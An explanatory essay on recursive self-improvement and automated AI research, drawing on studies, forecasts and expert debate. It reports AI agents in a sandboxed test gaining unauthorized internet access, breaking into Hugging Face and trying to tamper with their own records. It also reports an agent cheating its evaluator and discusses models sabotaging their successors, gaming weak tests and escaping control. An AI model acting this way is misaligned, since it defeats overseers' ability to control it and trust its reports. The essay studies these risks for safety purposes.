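The gap is the difference between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 percent, a result of 64.6 percent would close 23 percent of the gap, and 79.4 percent would close 97 percent. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed all the experiments. Their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

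### A test of open-ended research

Anthropic's agents worked on a problem with a fixed score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such tests cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much AI research. It describes a test based on finished but unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents received the central question of each of two papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach, but this test includes deciding what would count as a good answer, a part of research that a fixed score leaves out.

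### How much faster development has become

Models can speed up AI development by making coding and debugging faster, even if they do no open-ended research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the combined effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

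*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

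Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other companies move faster. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University warns in *When AI Builds AI* that almost all public evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and is not enough to measure or forecast how that research develops.

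A simple formula, Amdahl's law, connects the speed-up with the share of work that AI does. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If p is 0.26, the share of work that Claude leads, and Claude does that work instantly, S is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If progress depended only on labour and the index measured shares of working time, the tasks that Claude leads could not double the pace by themselves. Much of the gain needed to double it would have to come from the larger body of work that people and Claude do together. By the same formula, if people keep 10 percent of the work and do it no faster, development can become at most 10 times faster, however good the models get. Anthropic has already run into this effect, since people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

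### Whose self-improvement is it?

Whether any of this is recursive in the strict sense depends on what the "self" is. One model, a line of models and a whole company give different answers to the four questions:

| The "self" | What it can change | What lies outside it | Does one round alter how the next is made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in its scaffold | Notes, tools and perhaps scaffold code | Its weights and the training method | Only through the scaffold |
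| A line of models | Training code and data for its successor | The choice of goals, approval and release | Yes, as far as the models do the work |
| A company | Training methods, models, staff and tests | Chip factories, power supply, customers | Yes |

A Claude model that helps write training code does not improve by doing so, because its successor is a separate network with different weights. Improvements pass from one model to the next mainly through the company's code, data and experimental results, which both models share. If Claude writes a better tool for finding faults in training runs, both the next model and the engineers can use it.

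A test for recursion in a line of models would build a new model twice with the same staff, chips and time, once with help from the latest model and once with help from an older one. A better result with the latest model would show that improving the model had improved the process of building models. METR's estimate is some evidence of this, but a company that is also buying more chips and hiring more people does not provide a controlled comparison.

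When applied to a whole company, the test no longer separates new cases from old ones. Chip makers have long used computers to design the chips for better computers, and any firm that studies its mistakes and changes its methods would also pass. AI companies differ in that their product makes a growing share of these decisions. Chen and colleagues reflect this in their survey by giving automated AI research its own category, in which improvement "compounds across systems, not within one".

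### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* centres on AI helping to build better AI. He argued that separate AI services could do the many tasks in AI research, such as proposing designs, preparing data, writing code and running tests, and that better services would help researchers build better ones. In his view, AI would speed up its own development in this way, not by rewriting itself.

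Suppose one service designs networks, a second writes training code and a third looks for faults. Developers use all three to build a new version of the coding service, then use the new version to build a better design service. Progress speeds up, yet no service has changed itself or needs any goal beyond its current task. Drexler called this recursive technology improvement. He considered it more likely than a self-modifying agent because it extends the way people already develop AI, with development, testing and use as separate steps.

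His argument is sound as far as the mechanism goes. Anthropic's development appears to have sped up considerably, although none of its measured work is fully autonomous and no Claude model controls its own training.

The opposing case is that enough automation would turn Drexler's separate services into one system. Their separation depends on people, who pass results from one service to the next and decide which ones to use. If software takes over these steps, the design service's output goes straight to the coding service, a test accepts or rejects the result, and the new version joins the loop. The organisation then contains an improver, an evaluator and an acceptance rule, and can change all three. It would behave like a self-modifying program whose parts run on different machines. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence between a network that changes its weights and one that changes its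 memory supports this, because it shows that the location of the changing part can depend on how the system is described.

Current practice has also moved away from the many specialised services that Drexler described. In MASS, copies of one model fill every role. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If most of them run on the same few models, they are likely to share the same weaknesses, so one agent may fail to notice a fault that another introduces. Separate services with different training would be less likely to fail together.

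Many copies of a model are not a single agent, because they can work towards different goals and engineers can replace one part of the process without redesigning the rest. Whether an automated organisation counts as one self-improving system depends mostly on its acceptance rule, which determines which changes enter the next model. While people make that decision, the organisation as a whole may improve recursively, but the AI systems within it do not control their own improvement. Anthropic's essay describes a possible future in which AI systems would have that control, running a "virtual lab" while people mainly oversee and check it.

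### Does the self include the hardware?

Schmidhuber thinks cheaper computing has made self-improving software practical, but *full* recursive self-improvement also requires hardware that improves itself in the physical world. The Gödel machine, for example, could use its outputs to build a better computer. None of the language-model systems can do this. AlphaEvolve has contributed circuit designs to Google's chips, but factories using other companies' machines made the chips.

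Better code can speed up a training program only until the program uses the full capacity of its chips. A program that already uses 40 percent can become at most 2.5 times faster this way. Beyond that, a company needs more or better chips, or methods that require fewer calculations. Anthropic expects that if models ever build their successors without people, the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods will determine the pace of progress. It also lists chip production, power grids and the connections between chips as possible limits on progress before then.

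Hardware also makes the improvement loop slower and harder to reverse. A coding agent can test a new version of itself in hours and restore the old one if it fails, but a new chip design takes months to manufacture, and a bad one wastes materials and factory time. Luo and colleagues describe the same difficulty with robots, where every trial causes wear and restoring old software does not repair a broken part.

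Schmidhuber's strict definition concerns the learning algorithm and does not mention hardware. A program running on rented chips would therefore satisfy the definition if it could rewrite its whole learning algorithm and only useful rewrites survived, but it would still depend on other people to make faster chips.

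## What does the difference mean for catastrophic risk?

Warnings about recursive self-improvement often combine three claims: that a system rewrites itself, that its gains compound, and that people lose control of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the first doesn't imply the second and the second doesn't imply the third. For example, a program could rewrite its whole learning algorithm and still do no harm.

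Schmidhuber's seven-instruction learner rewrote itself, but it used its self-modifying instruction less and less as it ran out of things to learn. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, so improvements compound, but this has not led to a loss of control. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the chip example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

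People can also lose control of agents that aren't improving themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Without needing to rewrite how they learn, the agents communicated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

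Showing that loss of control would lead to catastrophe requires a further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to monitor, restrict and stop them. The gap can widen while safeguards are still more than adequate, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe. An argument that AI would cause human extinction must also explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive.

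### When gains compound

Let Aₙ be a system's ability after n rounds of improvement, and gₙ the proportion that the next round adds:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ(1 + gₙ)

Suppose the first round adds 10 percent. Growth is exponential if every later round also adds 10 percent, but it soon levels off if each round adds half as much as the one before.

| Gain per round | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
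|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 20.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 21.4% |

After one round, nobody could tell the two systems apart. Both might rewrite their own learning algorithms, or neither might.

The length of a round matters too. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) calls this the *generation time* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose every round adds 10 percent to ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Twenty rounds then take 105 months instead of 240, and growth is faster than exponential. In this model, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years, so ability would pass every finite level within that time.

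Ord proves that such a *singularity* requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough. Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that stay long. In practice, each round will probably always take some minimum time. If rounds cannot get shorter than a month, growth becomes exponential again, with ability doubling every 7.3 months instead of every 7.3 years. Ord also expects ability to level off eventually, perhaps because of limits on data, hardware or the type of algorithm.

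Whether growth counts as exponential can also depend on how people measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Today's self-editing agents, the systems closest to the strict definition, can redesign their scaffolds in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an agent good at AI research, so there is probably a low limit on how much these agents can improve. For this reason, Ord thinks a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold is very unlikely to take off. AI companies' development loops can produce much larger improvements because they train new models, but training each one takes months.

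### Ideas, compute, time and evaluation

How much the next round of improvement adds depends largely on how hard new ideas are to find, how much computing power research needs, how long experiments take, and how well the evaluator detects real progress.

Economists describe the difficulty of finding ideas with a model that Chan and colleagues apply to fully automated AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

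Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much adding labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software supplies more labour. Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the plausible range extends below 1. With the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress would be ten times faster after about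 a year and a half.

That calculation assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true value of r could be higher.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Its model separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Gains therefore accelerate only if the returns on both are greater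 than 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

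This model covers only the computing power needed to run automated researchers, but research also needs computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, labour could readily substitute for computing power, so a shortage of chips need not stop acceleration. But a shortage might stop it if researchers can only test ideas in experiments as large as the leading models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes this limit on experiments more plausible by suggesting that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that work best at large scale.

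Time is also a constraint. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without repeating the whole run, but nobody knows how much they can improve it that way. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page that even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine the results, which could limit their speed.

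A weak evaluator can make an agent's progress, and so any intelligence explosion, look faster than it is. Suppose an agent's ability rises 4 percent per round, but its score rises 10 percent because the agent also gets better at exploiting weaknesses in the test. After 20 rounds, its score is 6.7 times as high as at the start, but its ability is only 2.2 times as high.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether gains will compound for long. Two METR researchers write in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models improve. Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement might set off an intelligence explosion but probably won't.

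### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a sudden take-off

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about this in 2008, which they and colleagues later published as a book. Yudkowsky expected "FOOM", a sudden increase in one AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, quotes his definition, in which the increase would take weeks or hours. The AI would then be far more intelligent than anything else around and could quickly develop technologies that would take people decades.

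His argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Human progress is only weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because the brain itself stays the same.
2. An AI that can rewrite its own thinking can put its gains back into the process that produced them, like an investor who reinvests interest.
3. Such a loop should either fizzle out or run away, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.
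4. The jump should come when the AI understands the theory of AI as well as human researchers do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, wrote that being able to rewrite its own source code would not be enough.

Hanson accepted that growth could speed up a great deal. He saw human history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last. But he objected to the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind, since innovations usually come from many contributors and spread between them. Hanson (2023) made the case again in *What are reasonable AI fears*, arguing that very sudden advances, technologies that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare.

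If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the first two are closely linked, because an AI able to improve itself would probably advance quickly. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would rise to 1 in 100. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much Hanson's argument depends on treating self-improvement like other technologies.

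Yudkowsky's mechanism looks less likely if AI improves mainly through an external loop. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected at the time that an AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that its mind would come from learning. Today's language models fit that description well. A model cannot greatly improve its weights just by editing a few thousand lines of code, and a large increase in capability within hours is hard to reconcile with training runs that take months.

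His argument about feedback still holds, though, because, as Drexler argued, AI can speed up its own development without any program rewriting itself. If models took over all the research at an AI company, the human brain would no longer be the fixed part that limits progress.

Hanson's picture better fits current development, which involves thousands of researchers, several competing companies and chips made by others. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. But a four-month gap matters more when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, it would equal 40 months of today's progress. Ord likewise warns that acceleration could let one developer take a decisive lead over rivals only a few months behind.

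Secrecy could weaken Hanson's argument further. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason was to avoid helping competitors. Others expected companies to keep releasing their best models because they need revenue and investment.

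### How the risks compare

The location of the improver and the evaluator affects how people can intervene.

| | Self-rewriting system | External learning loop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Code edits can take seconds, but a fixed model limits the gains | Training a new model takes months, though automation may shorten this |
| Visibility | People can read changes to code but not easily changes to weights, and the system may be able to edit its own records | Engineers can record every change where the system cannot alter it |
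| Computing power | Small edits need little beyond what the system already runs on | Large training runs need a data centre, whose operator can stop them |
| Evaluator | The system may be able to rewrite it | It stays fixed, including its faults |
| Goals | They have to survive each rewrite | Each training run can introduce new errors |

An external loop gives people more opportunities to inspect a change, reject it or stop the process. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Ord proposes that AI companies report their generation times, which would show whether their rounds of improvement were getting shorter.

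These opportunities help only if people use them well. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also sabotage the development of its successors. It could do this without modifying itself, by influencing the code or data that engineers use for the next model. Anthropic, which is automating much of its own research, writes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

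An external loop can accelerate just as a self-rewriting system can, because the equation for compounding gains doesn't depend on whether the improver is inside or outside the system. Faster progress can also be dangerous even while people remain in control. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. A government or company that stayed in full control of its AI could also use a sudden lead to seize power.

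An evaluator outside the system can still be wrong, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents showed when it cheated, so an external loop can optimise a faulty measure. A self-rewriting system might make this worse by changing the tests.

### When a safety failure outlasts its repair

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that an outside check can also keep an unsafe program in use after someone has found the fault. In the study, language models repeatedly edited small agent programs to make them cheaper to run or easier to maintain. The programs handled permissions, such as whether an agent may open a file or publish something for a user. The editing models never changed, so these were external learning loops, although the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement.

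One of the failures developed like this:

1. The original program checks for permission before every protected action.
2. An edited version saves the answer and checks again only when the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, gets a new version number. This costs less and passes every test.
3. The service then lets one user pass permission on to another. If the first user withdraws it, the second user's token keeps the same version number.
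4. The edited program continues to act without permission, while the original would have stopped.

In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 24 programs that passed every initial test. After the researchers introduced a new rule of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs were unsafe. All the original programs still worked correctly.

The researchers then tested what happens when a system keeps an archive of earlier versions, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They ran 48 separate histories and changed the rules partway through. When the system chose programs by their old scores, 22 histories ended with an unsafe program in use, even though all 22 of their archives contained a correct one. No history ended with an unsafe program in use when the system retested its programs and updated the scores.

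Retesting did not fully solve the problem. On new combinations of events that the original tests did not cover, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores. The evaluator could only find the kinds of failure its tests included.

A second problem occurred even when the rules stayed the same. Many improvement loops keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails. This is sensible if the current program works, but otherwise it leaves a faulty program running. Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models 42 faulty programs each. In 14 cases, the current program and both replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

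The version the editors started from also mattered. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds when the editors started from the faulty code, compared with only one when they started from the original. The size of the difference varied between editing models.

A larger experiment showed that systems could preserve both safety and savings. Those that ran the full tests from the beginning, or returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43 percent less to run on average. This figure excludes the cost of testing, which could outweigh the savings for a rarely used program.

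The study used small tasks, correct original programs and reliable tests, and did not let the editors improve themselves. A self-rewriting system could have the same problems and might also change the rule for returning to an earlier version. The success-story algorithm would automatically reconsider old changes, but only if unsafe actions reduced the reward.

### What researchers expect

In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Aguirre calls full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argues that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people, and he sees companies getting closer to removing people from the process altogether.

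In the same article, Thickstun traces the fear to the idea of a runaway superintelligence and thinks a gradual process is more realistic. He says experiments in which models train and improve other models have so far brought minor improvements instead of big creative leaps. AI has since made such leaps in mathematics, including the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, but a proof doesn't by itself produce a better model.

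Bentley is more sceptical. He told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense", and pointed out that computer systems have improved themselves through evolution and reinforcement learning for decades. He also objects that AI depends on human expertise and physical hardware. This is a strong objection to the idea of an isolated program improving without limit, but it is weaker if the improvement happens inside an AI company, which can supply the hardware and let models do more of the research.

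Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that people may hand over responsibility so gradually that there is never an obvious "last" model built by humans. If so, a safety rule that takes effect only once AI becomes fully autonomous might have no clear starting point.

Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at leading AI companies generally took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The sample doesn't represent the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers sought out researchers who had worked on or thought about the subject. The interviews also took place before most of the recent increase in automation at Anthropic.

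The participants' most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Either could happen with an external learning loop. The participants disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines" that trigger a major response when a company crosses them, but almost all wanted companies to be more open about their work.
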